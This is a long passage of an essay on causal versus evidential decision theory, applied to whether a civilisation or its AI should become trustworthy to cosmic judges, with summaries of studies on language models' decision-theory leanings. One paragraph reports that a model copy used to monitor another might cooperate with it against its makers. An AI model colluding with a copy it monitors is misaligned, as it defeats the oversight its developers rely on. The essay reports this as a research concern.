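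The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in case Newcomb's problem ever arises, although taking one box is itself irrational. Causal decision theorists can then say that a two-boxer may have prepared badly but still makes the best choice in her situation. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers a causal theory on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent *creates* in the long run, not how much she has. The one-boxer didn't create the million, because it was in the box before she chose.

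Defenders of the other standard think it odd to call a disposition rational and then condemn the acts that come from it. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a theory in Gauthier's tradition, but grants that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer it to causal decision theory. It argues instead that a disposition-based theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. That seems the right thing to argue about, because both sides agree that travellers in the desert who would pay get rescued, and that paying once in town costs them $1,000 and gains them nothing.

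People want different things from a theory of rationality. Parents deciding how to bring up a child have good reason to ask which kinds of people others will trust. A traveller who is already in town and deciding whether to pay $1,000 might reasonably ask only what paying would achieve. Both standards favour becoming trustworthy if a civilisation can still change what kind of agent it is before the judges examine it. They differ on whether it would be rational to leave the stars alone after the judges had let it in.

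## Can an agent make itself, or an AI it builds, trustworthy in advance?

Before the judges examine it, a civilisation that expects to take the stars once admitted can turn itself into one that would leave the stars alone. This is rational under causal decision theory, because the change would cause the judges to admit it. Refusal would leave it with 10, and being admitted and leaving the stars alone is worth 100, so it should accept a loss of up to 90 for a change that is certain to get it in.

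Decision theorists call such a step a precommitment, meaning an earlier act that fixes a later act or makes it likely. The agent might do this by changing the later act's effects, its own desires, or how it makes decisions. Only in the last case is the later act irrational according to causal decision theory.

### Bonds and contracts

Suppose the civilisation leaves something worth 15 with a third party, who will return it only if the civilisation never takes the stars. Once admitted, the civilisation would gain 10 by taking them but lose the deposit of 15, so causal decision theory recommends restraint after admission as well as before. The deposit has to be larger if the theft might go undetected. If the third party would notice only half the time, the expected loss is 7.5, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 20.

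A bond gives even an agent with no scruples a reason to keep its word. Kavka's billionaire ruled out contracts of this kind because someone who stood to lose his house if he didn't drink the toxin would have an ordinary reason to drink it.

The hard part is finding someone to hold the deposit. The holder must be able to tell whether the civilisation took the stars, and be willing to keep the deposit if it did and return it if it didn't. Human firms can rely on courts for this. Civilisations that share no institutions would have to find a holder both sides trusted. If the judges held the deposit, a weak newcomer couldn't make them return it.

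Bargaining over contracts seems fairly easy when somebody can guarantee enforcement. *CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways of getting AI language models to cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma. In one, the models vote on proposed contracts and then decide whether to accept the winner. A single well-designed proposal was often enough to get every model to cooperate. Reputation worked significantly worse than repeated play, and the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

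### Changing what the agent wants or how it decides

If nobody can hold a bond, the civilisation could try to make itself care about keeping its word. If it counted breaking a promise to the judges as a loss of 12, holding back once inside would be the right choice under causal decision theory.

People acquire motives like this through habit and upbringing, and a civilisation might use its schools and laws. That would be slow, and it might not work. Suppose trying lowers the payoff by 5 and has a 40% chance of succeeding before the judges arrive, and the judges can always tell whether it has succeeded. The expected payoff from trying is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 41, compared with 10 from doing nothing. The new motive could also cause trouble in other dealings, since a civilisation that can't bear to break a promise would keep even a bad one it was tricked into making.

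A machine could change itself much faster by rewriting its own code, and it wouldn't have to change what it wanted. It could replace causal decision theory with a rule such as "carry out any agreement that was worth making". After the judges had let it in, it would leave the stars alone even though taking them would gain it 10. That choice is irrational under causal decision theory, which the machine would no longer be using.

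In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld holds that a causal decision theorist would modify itself to behave like a follower of a non-causal theory in *some* problems like Newcomb's. Suppose, for example, that somebody will copy a program at noon, and the two copies will play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program cares equally about both copies. If it does nothing, and each copy then cares only about its own payoff, both will defect and get 1 each. If it adds a rule in the morning to cooperate with its copies, both will inherit the rule and get 3 each. Causal decision theory recommends adding the rule, because this one edit changes what both copies do. By the afternoon it is too late, because a copy could add the rule only to itself and would get 0 instead of 1.

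So causal decision theory sometimes implies that its followers should stop following it. As Parfit argued in defending the self-interest theory, a theory about which acts are rational doesn't have to imply that people should always be disposed to perform those acts. But an engineer who installs causal decision theory in a machine that can rewrite itself shouldn't assume that the machine will keep using it for long.

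### Monday's change and Sunday's evidence

Suppose the civilisation amends its constitution on Monday so that it can never take the stars. Judges who examine it on Tuesday will find a civilisation that holds back, and will admit it. But if the judges collected all their evidence on Sunday, the amendment can't affect their verdict, and it costs the civilisation 10. Let w be the probability that the verdict depends on evidence the amendment can still influence. The amendment is worthwhile if

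90w > 10(1 − w), which means w > 0.1.

The civilisation could do better still by writing an exception into the amendment. It would leave the stars alone if the judges looked after Monday, and take them if the judges looked before. This keeps the gain of 90 and avoids the loss of 10. So a causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself freely doesn't become trustworthy towards everyone. In Newcomb's problem, it would become an agent that takes one box if the predictor scanned it after the change and both boxes if the predictor scanned it earlier. The civilisation would have a reason to leave out the exception only if Tuesday's judges might see it as a sign of bad character.

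Sunday's judges might have predicted the amendment, but they would have based that prediction on what the civilisation was like on Sunday, and making the amendment on Monday wouldn't change their prediction. A causal decision theorist therefore wouldn't amend its constitution to influence them, and good forecasters would know this.

For a distant host, "Sunday" could be a very long time ago. Light that reaches an observer two million light years away today left Earth before our species existed. If the host decides now using that light, nothing humanity does next Monday can affect the decision. Humanity could still influence a decision the host makes in two million years, so it has more to gain from changing early if the host keeps reviewing its verdicts. However, if Monday is taking place inside the judges' own simulation, they have not yet reached a verdict, and what humanity does that day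 can still affect it.

Christopher Meacham's agents do what they would have committed themselves to do before they had any evidence, so the date wouldn't matter to them. Suppose such an agent learns that the judges looked on Sunday. It considers what probability it would have given, before it had any evidence, to a commitment coming in time to influence the verdict. If that probability is more than 0.1, it leaves the stars alone. A causal decision theorist will ask why an agent should be bound by a commitment it never made. The policy would have looked best to an agent that didn't yet know which of these situations it would be in, but this agent does know, and in its situation it loses 10 by restraint and gains nothing.

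### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known attempt to show that self-interested people should become trustworthy. Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the time, so he defects in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else.

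Whether constrained or straightforward maximisers do better depends on how well people can recognise one another. Suppose people meet in pairs and play once. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the exploited cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that she mistakes him for a cooperator while he recognises her, and he exploits her. In all other cases, both defect.

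Everyone can therefore count on 1/3 as a baseline. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 whenever she cooperates successfully and loses 1/3 whenever somebody exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he exploits somebody:

Constrained: 1/3 + rp × 1/3 − (1 − r)q × 1/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + rq × 2/3

Subtracting the baseline and multiplying by 3, the constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. This simplifies to rp > (1 + r)q, or

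p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better on average than straightforward maximisers only if p is more than three times q. For example, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a constrained maximiser averages about 0.42 and a straightforward maximiser about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser averages about 0.38 and the straightforward maximiser about 0.43.

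The condition is harder to meet when constrained maximisers are rare. If they make up a tenth of the population, p has to be more than eleven times q, because each one then has few chances to cooperate and many chances to be fooled. Even if almost everyone is a constrained maximiser, p still has to be about twice q. So a newcomer that doesn't know what share of civilisations are trustworthy doesn't know how good its judgement of others needs to be.

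The values of p and q may also change, because straightforward maximisers gain by learning to look like cooperators, and cooperators gain by getting better at spotting the imitators. If imitation were so good that q equalled p, becoming a constrained maximiser would have no advantage in any population.

Causal decision theorists can accept all of this. If an agent can choose its disposition before it meets anyone, and the choice will affect how others treat it, they can apply their formula by comparing the effects of each disposition. Gauthier also concludes that a constrained maximiser acts rationally each time she cooperates, because her act comes from a rational disposition. Causal decision theorists reject this because, if her partner has already decided to cooperate and will never meet her again, she would get 1/3 more by defecting.

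### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can read each other's code, so they may not have to guess what their partners are like. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a prisoner's dilemma played once between programs that do this. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

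The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz had earlier considered a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program. But any difference in the code makes both programs defect, even an added comment that has no effect on what the program does.

Critch considers a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. One might expect both to fail to find a proof and defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them got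 it right at first.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument goes like this:

1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will. So if P has a short enough proof, P is true. Anyone can prove this conditional by reading FairBot's code.
2. According to a result in logic called Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
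3. So there is a proof of P. If the maximum length is large enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a real proof, although it sounds circular. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. It can combine these two results to prove P, and P is then true because the theorem assumes that P is true if it is provable. So we have shown that if S is provable, then P. This is equivalent to S, so we have proved S, and P follows.

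Earlier versions of this result allowed proofs of any length, so no real computer could have run the programs. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This works because the number of symbols needed to write down a limit grows much more slowly than the limit, which leaves room for the proof. He also shows that any two programs, identical or not, will cooperate with each other if each cooperates when it finds such a proof, searches far enough, and allows extra length for opponents with longer code.

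FairBot is also safe from exploitation. If its opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that the opponent will cooperate (assuming the proof system is sound), so FairBot defects too. FairBot misses some chances to exploit others, though. It cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting.

A causal decision theorist choosing a program to play against FairBot could submit another FairBot. That would get her 2, whereas a program that always defects would get her 1. Her choice affects what the opponent does, because the opponent reads the program she submits.

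Critch thinks causal decision theory still has a problem when we consider the choice from the program's point of view. He imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment, so neither answer can influence the other. By causal reasoning, each program would do better to print "defect" and get 3 instead of 2. He replies that this outcome is logically impossible, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it.

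Causal decision theorists often evaluate acts that an agent could perform but is certain she won't, such as jumping off a cliff. A program's output, however, follows from its code, so supposing that FairBot prints "defect" means supposing either that it has different code, which its opponent would have read, or that the computer malfunctions. Causal decision theory can treat the output as if somebody had reached in and altered it, but the program doesn't have that choice. The theory fits the programmer's choice much better.

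Judges of civilisations would find it hard to use a method like this. A civilisation has no source code, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. The judges would also have to be sure that the code they read was the code running. An AI is still a more promising candidate than its makers, because the makers could at least give the judges a complete description of it.

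### Building an AI that others will assess

Designing an AI is an ordinary causal act, even if the AI will make choices that are irrational under causal decision theory. Its builders can follow one decision theory and give it another. They have reason to make it trustworthy if the design can influence the people, machines or civilisations that will later decide whether to trust it.

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence with bringing up a child. Parents have moral and prudential reasons to raise children who respect their community's norms, and he thinks humanity has similar reasons to make its superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen". Such an AI would cooperate broadly and respect the preferences of the cosmic host. It could pursue some aims of its own and have some say in the norms, but it wouldn't decide how much say it had. The host might give every civilisation one vote, for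 example, or give older civilisations more votes. If members of the host were in conflict, a good citizen might try to help them make peace.

Bostrom thinks a host could welcome such an AI for several reasons. It would be better able than we are to work out what the norms require and to carry them out in our region. Even an AI that only partly shared the host's aims could be a useful trading partner. An AI that fully shared them would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, which limits the harm its creation could do to the host.

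Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognise the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. He thinks they would probably act on the prudential reasons, but would act on the moral ones only if they had moral motives. He leaves out that what an AI counts as a prudential reason depends on its decision theory. If the host will watch what the AI does and respond, a causal decision theorist has as much reason to behave well as anyone. But if the host has already made a forecast from general facts about young civilisations, a causal decision theorist would see no prudential reason for restraint. Greater intelligence wouldn't change its mind, because it hasn't overlooked anything that the theory counts.

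This fits Bostrom's remark that an AI's cooperativeness may matter more to the host than the direction of its goals, and may depend partly on its decision theory. He also mentions how easily resources can satisfy its goals, and builders may find this easier to influence. Suppose an AI would soon have all it wanted, and the contested stars were worth only 1 to it instead of 10. Causal decision theory would then recommend restraint if it raised the chance of admission by more than 0.01, rather than 0.1. Builders could gain this advantage without deciding which theory of rational choice is correct. But if restraint had no effect on admission, the AI would still take the stars, because they would still be worth something to it.

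Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains why an AI company would want to know which decision theory its models favour. Models inclined towards evidential decision theory might find it easier to cooperate with their own copies, even without communicating. This could make them more trustworthy to other agents, which might also find it easier to cooperate with them. But it could make them less trustworthy to their makers, because a copy used to monitor another might cooperate with it against the people relying on them.

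### What language models favour

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test language models on decision problems like Newcomb's. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the set, now called DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. The study found that models that understood decision theory better also agreed more with evidential decision theory.

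In June 2026, Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models, and both understanding and agreement increased when a model spent more computation on its answers. But most of the questions don't distinguish evidential decision theory from functional decision theory. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that evidential decision theory recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory instead, and it chose their shared answer 10 times. These numbers rely on the model's own judgement of what each theory recommends, because no expert had labelled the questions for functional decision theory. Anthropic adds that recognising it was being tested may have influenced the model.

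*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post on models current in early 2026, offers similar evidence. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Neither causal decision theory nor the simple evidential calculation recommends both choices.

Some of the attitude questions measure attitudes poorly. In one example, from a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal decision theorist. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but someone could easily say "no" without accepting causal decision theory.

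What a model endorses may also differ from what it does in a game. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it couldn't control what the other player did. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o, an older model, chose fairly randomly throughout. Each setting had only ten trials, so small differences mean little.

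The models mostly explained their cooperation as the best way to get a high payoff for themselves and rarely mentioned the total payoff for both players, as one would expect from a selfish agent that reasons evidentially. But Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score would be easy to exploit.

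It is less clear how far builders can choose a model's attitude. In 2026, a researcher tried to steer models towards the cosmic host by putting a constitution in their prompts. The models chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's norms in 30 imaginary scenarios. A constitution that gave the host a 90% chance of existing raised Gemini 3 Pro's preference for the host's norms by 17 percentage points. A document that never mentioned the cosmos, and only encouraged the model to choose policies that many agents could share, raised it by 25. Claude Opus 4.6 moved much less, by about 3 points with the first document and about 3 more with the second. Most of these results came from only three runs, and language models had written the scenarios. The second document also left out the first one's strict priority on preventing suffering, which may explain part of the difference. The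 researcher couldn't tell whether the models were reasoning about decision theory or just responding to the wording.

Training can have a larger effect, even when nobody intends it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training the model Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores above average. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. If a share c of the copies cooperate, then against a randomly chosen copy a cooperator scores c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 on average, and a defector scores 2c. Defecting always scores 1 more on average, so the training strengthens it, even though every copy would score higher if all cooperated than if all defected.

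The effect spread beyond the game. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct. On the attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they doubt that companies will train models on anything so direct. They think the pressure toward causal decision theory would probably be weaker in more varied games between AIs, and that further training might easily reverse it.

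Builders who want to choose a decision theory for their AI would also have to decide how precisely to specify it. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* argues against telling Claude to follow exactly functional decision theory, because nobody has yet solved decision theory. The commenter would rather tell Claude what a good theory should achieve and why this matters. That would leave room to correct mistakes, but it would give a judge less information for predicting what the AI would do about the stars.

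## Does the theory fail against a predictor who works against the agent?

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor expected. Under causal decision theory, then, nothing you learn about yourself while deliberating changes which act is better. A hostile predictor can set up a choice in which each act is best only if the predictor expected a different one. Settling on an act is then evidence that you should do something else. Critics have used this pattern to build several counterexamples to the theory, including a scheme for taking money from people who follow it.

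### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took one such case from an old story. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides through the night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, makes survival worth 100 and death worth 0. Death wrote the city in an appointment book weeks ago, the book is never wrong, and the man knows this:

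| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

The man can't change the book. If Death's surprise makes him 80% sure that it lists Aleppo, staying is worth 80 and fleeing is worth 20, so he should stay. But deciding to stay is excellent evidence that the book lists Damascus, which makes fleeing look better. If he then decides to flee, staying looks better again. An evidential decision theorist doesn't keep switching, because she expects to die wherever she goes and values both options at 0.

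The judges could put the young civilisation in a similar position. Suppose it could gain 10 by raiding either of two contested clusters. The judges have already sent their only probe to the cluster they expected the civilisation to raid, and their forecasts are right 80% of the time. If they expected restraint, they chose the cluster by tossing a coin. They will refuse the civilisation if the probe detects a raid and admit it otherwise. The more the civilisation leans towards raiding one cluster, the more reason it has to think the probe is there, and so the safer the other cluster looks.

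Unlike the man in Damascus, the civilisation has a safe option, since holding back is worth 100 wherever the probe is. Raiding a cluster is worth 110 if the probe is at the other one and 10 if it isn't, so raiding is better than holding back only if the civilisation is more than 90% sure that the probe is at the other cluster. It might start out that sure, but planning the raid would be evidence that the probe was at the cluster it planned to raid. If the civilisation expects to hold back, it thinks the probe is equally likely to be at either cluster. A raid then has an expected value of only 60, so the civilisation has no reason to change its mind.

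### The psychopath button

In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Solomon assigns pressing a value of 100 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and assigns not pressing a value of 0. Paul's probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.05 if he doesn't.

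Suppose Paul starts out 95% sure that he isn't a psychopath. Pressing the button won't turn him into one, so under causal decision theory pressing is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, and he should press. Many people think he shouldn't. He also shouldn't press under evidential decision theory, where pressing is worth −890.

But a probability of 0.05 is right only if Paul is sure that he won't press. If x is his probability of pressing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.85x, and the causal value of pressing is 45 − 935x:

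| Paul's probability of pressing | Probability that he is a psychopath | Causal value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −423 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −890 |

So causal decision theory recommends pressing if Paul expects not to press, and not pressing if he expects to press.

### Waiting for the advice to settle

One proposed repair is to allow only "ratifiable" acts. An act is ratifiable if it would still have the best expected effects after you learned that you were going to do it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Neither of Paul's acts is ratifiable, because if he knew he would press, not pressing would be better by 890, and if he knew he wouldn't, pressing would be better by 45. He therefore has no ratifiable option unless he can leave the choice to chance. Pressing with a probability of about 4.8% is ratifiable, because both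 acts then have an expected value of 0.

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce treat deliberation as a process. Paul works out which act looks better, becomes a little more confident that he will do it, revises his probability of being a psychopath, and calculates again. He stops at an equilibrium, where calculating again would change nothing. He reaches it when he is about 4.8% confident that he will press. The man in Damascus stops when he is equally confident of staying and fleeing, at which point each act is worth 50.

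This process can end in a state quite different from the agent's first inclination. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, you may take a red, a green or a transparent box. The transparent box always holds £100. If a predictor expected you to take red, red holds £120 and green £130. If she expected green, red holds £90 and green £70. If she expected transparent, both hold £100. If you think the three predictions equally likely, red is best, but leaning towards red makes green look better. Deliberation settles when you are two-thirds confident of taking red and one-third confident of taking green, since each then seems worth £110. If the predictor is never wrong, though, you will get £120 if you take red and only £70 if you take green.

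Once Paul reaches equilibrium, both acts are worth 0, so it isn't obvious what he should do. According to Solomon, he could pick either one, or he could treat the 4.8% as the probability with which he should press. The second option comes close to the common intuition, because he almost certainly won't press.

Joyce replied to Egan in 2012 that causal decision theory doesn't tell Paul to act on his first calculation, because he hasn't yet used all the information available to him. Unlike Arntzenius, Joyce also thinks that someone can rationally choose an act he knows he will regret. This view is persuasive for the man in Damascus, who will regret going to either city, so his regret can't show that he chose the wrong one. It is less persuasive for Paul. If he may pick either act at equilibrium, he may press the button, and a moment later he will think it 90% likely that he has killed himself,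 a risk he could have avoided by doing nothing.

Solomon suspects that the intuition against pressing comes from risk aversion. He uses a formula by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which starts from an act's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, pressing is worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so Paul shouldn't press even on his initial beliefs. Causal decision theorists who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can dismiss the intuition instead. If Paul were 99% sure that he wasn't a psychopath, the same formula would favour pressing, but Solomon points out that any plausible theory must allow pressing at some level of confidence.

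### A scheme for taking money

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

The seller left at most one box empty, so the buyer's probabilities of finding money in each box must add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities is therefore 0.5 or more, and buying that box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so causal decision theory recommends buying. But whichever box he buys will be empty three times out of four, so he loses an average of 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25. An evidential decision theorist buys nothing. Once he has paid, the causal decision theorist will agree that he made a bad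 deal, because he then treats his purchase as evidence that the box is empty.

The buyer's loss is harder to excuse than the two-boxer's smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem, because the two-boxer never had the chance of a million, whereas the buyer could have kept his money by walking away. Anyone who can predict causal decision theorists also has a reason to offer them such deals.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he views that purchase as an outside observer would, so he expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. He would also pay if he followed evidential decision theory on Monday but expected to follow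 causal decision theory on Tuesday.

### Can the buyer protect himself?

A buyer whom nobody could predict would be safe, but the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The buyer would still expect a profit of at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but would lose 5.5 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller could predict some computer programs perfectly by reading their code.

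The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box, which would earn him at least 50 cents on average if the seller couldn't predict the toss and filled the boxes as usual. But the standard theory never requires him to toss a coin. And if the seller could see the toss and empty both boxes in response, the buyer would lose money by tossing it, so the theory would recommend against it.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that the buyer should buy either box, because an act has to maximise expected utility at the moment of choice and none of the buyer's acts does. If he expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy neither, both probably contain money. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If she can foresee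 it, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone holding that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. That view would leave a predictable agent without advice, but Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that can advise agents such as computer programs.

Risk aversion doesn't solve the problem either. If the buyer squares his probabilities, a box with an even chance of holding $3 is worth −$1 + $3 × 0.25 = −$0.25, and he declines it. But once he is confident that he will decline, he thinks both boxes are probably full, so buying looks attractive again.

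Another option is to change the theory so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday. Planning to buy nothing is better than paying $0.20, so he avoids the certain loss. This doesn't help when there is only one decision, and it can make trivial details matter. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If you have to follow the plan you would have committed to at your first decision, you should take one box, but only because somebody offered you a peppermint before the scan.

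The buyer could also consider several probability distributions at once, one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second probably is. If he judges each act by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better on every distribution. This repair is promising, but someone so cautious would also turn down some bets that most people would accept.

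Schwarz finds a case of Gallow's more puzzling. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the next one and −$100 in the one before it. Suppose you take A. If you expect to keep it, you think A holds $0 and B holds $100. If you expect to swap, you think A holds −$100 and B holds $0. Either way, you expect swapping to leave you $40 better off after the fee, so causal decision theory recommends it, and if the predictor is never wrong you end up $60 poorer. An evidential decision theorist keeps the box she first took and loses nothing.

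Indecision doesn't help here, because swapping is better whatever you expect to do. Schwarz replies that the game favours evidential decision theorists much as Newcomb's problem does. The predictor puts $0 in the box an evidential decision theorist takes first and −$100 in the box a causal decision theorist takes first.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Arif Ahmed's counterexample has no predictor. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents a version in which you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either choice is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guaranteed that you would keep it down:

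| | Past and laws guarantee arm down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Causal decision theory recommends raising your arm, because you can't affect the past or the laws of nature, and raising it is better by $9 whether or not they guaranteed that you would keep it down. But if you raise it, they can't have guaranteed that you would keep it down, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas you are certain to win $1 if you keep it down. Ahmed and Kment both think you should keep it down.

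The causal formula goes wrong in how it evaluates acts you don't perform. On Lewis's account, if you had raised your arm, the past would have been almost the same, and a tiny violation of the laws of nature would have let your arm go up. The formula therefore gives weight to a $10 prize that nobody could win. Some philosophers instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ. This gives the right answer here, but Kment describes a similar bet, about the laws, where it gives the wrong one.

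Kment proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision doesn't affect. On this view, you should follow evidential decision theory if those facts determine your choice, follow causal decision theory if they don't, and take a weighted average of the two if you are unsure. Sandgren and Williamson propose a different solution, Selective Causal Decision Theory, which they hope will handle Ahmed's cases and still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon agrees that it does well on Ahmed's cases but doubts that it always recommends two-boxing.

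### Hostile predictors and the contested stars

The seller's trick can also work against a civilisation deciding whether to hold back. Suppose the judges again have one probe, but admission is worth only 15. Holding back is then worth 15, a raid the probe detects is worth 10, and a raid it misses is worth 25. At least one cluster has no more than an even chance of containing the probe, so raiding that cluster seems to be worth at least 17.5. But the judges are right 80% of the time, so civilisations that raid get only 13 on average. If causal decision theory recommends a raid here, that is a good reason to doubt its way of calculating.

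In that example, restraint affects the verdict because the probe may see a raid. If the verdict is already fixed, the choice doesn't have this instability. Taking the stars is better by 10 whatever the civilisation expects to do, so taking them is ratifiable, and deliberation ends with that choice. Judging each act by its worst probability distribution also favours taking them.

Ahmed's bet threatens this result more, because raising your arm also looks better in every column. But in his bet it is impossible to raise your arm and win the $10, whereas a civilisation can take the stars and be admitted if the judges misjudge it. Someone could therefore reject the causal advice in Ahmed's bet and still accept the advice to take the stars.

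Kment's theory can recommend restraint. With a 95% accurate forecast, holding back is better by 80 under evidential decision theory and worse by 10 under causal decision theory. If the theory's weights on these two results equal the civilisation's credences, the civilisation should hold back when it is more than one-ninth confident that facts it can't affect determine its choice. Holding back still wouldn't help it get admitted. The theory would favour holding back only because it is evidence that the judges had already said yes.

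## Does evidential decision theory give a reason for restraint towards agents one cannot affect?

Under evidential decision theory, the young civilisation can have a reason to hold back even if the judges reached their verdict long ago. Suppose they based it on a forecast, and such forecasts are right 90% of the time whichever act the agent goes on to choose. If the civilisation holds back, it should be 90% confident that the judges admitted it. If it takes the stars, it should be 90% confident that they refused:

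Holding back: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

Taking the stars: 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20

Restraint gives up stars worth 10, but the probability of admission is 0.9 with restraint and 0.1 without it, a difference worth 80. If the forecast is right with probability a, restraint is better when 100a > 110(1 − a) + 10a, which means a > 0.55.

Evidential decision theory favours restraint only if the chance of admission is more than 0.1 higher with restraint than without it. The threshold is the same as with judges who watch, but here restraint doesn't have to cause the difference.

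### Superrationality

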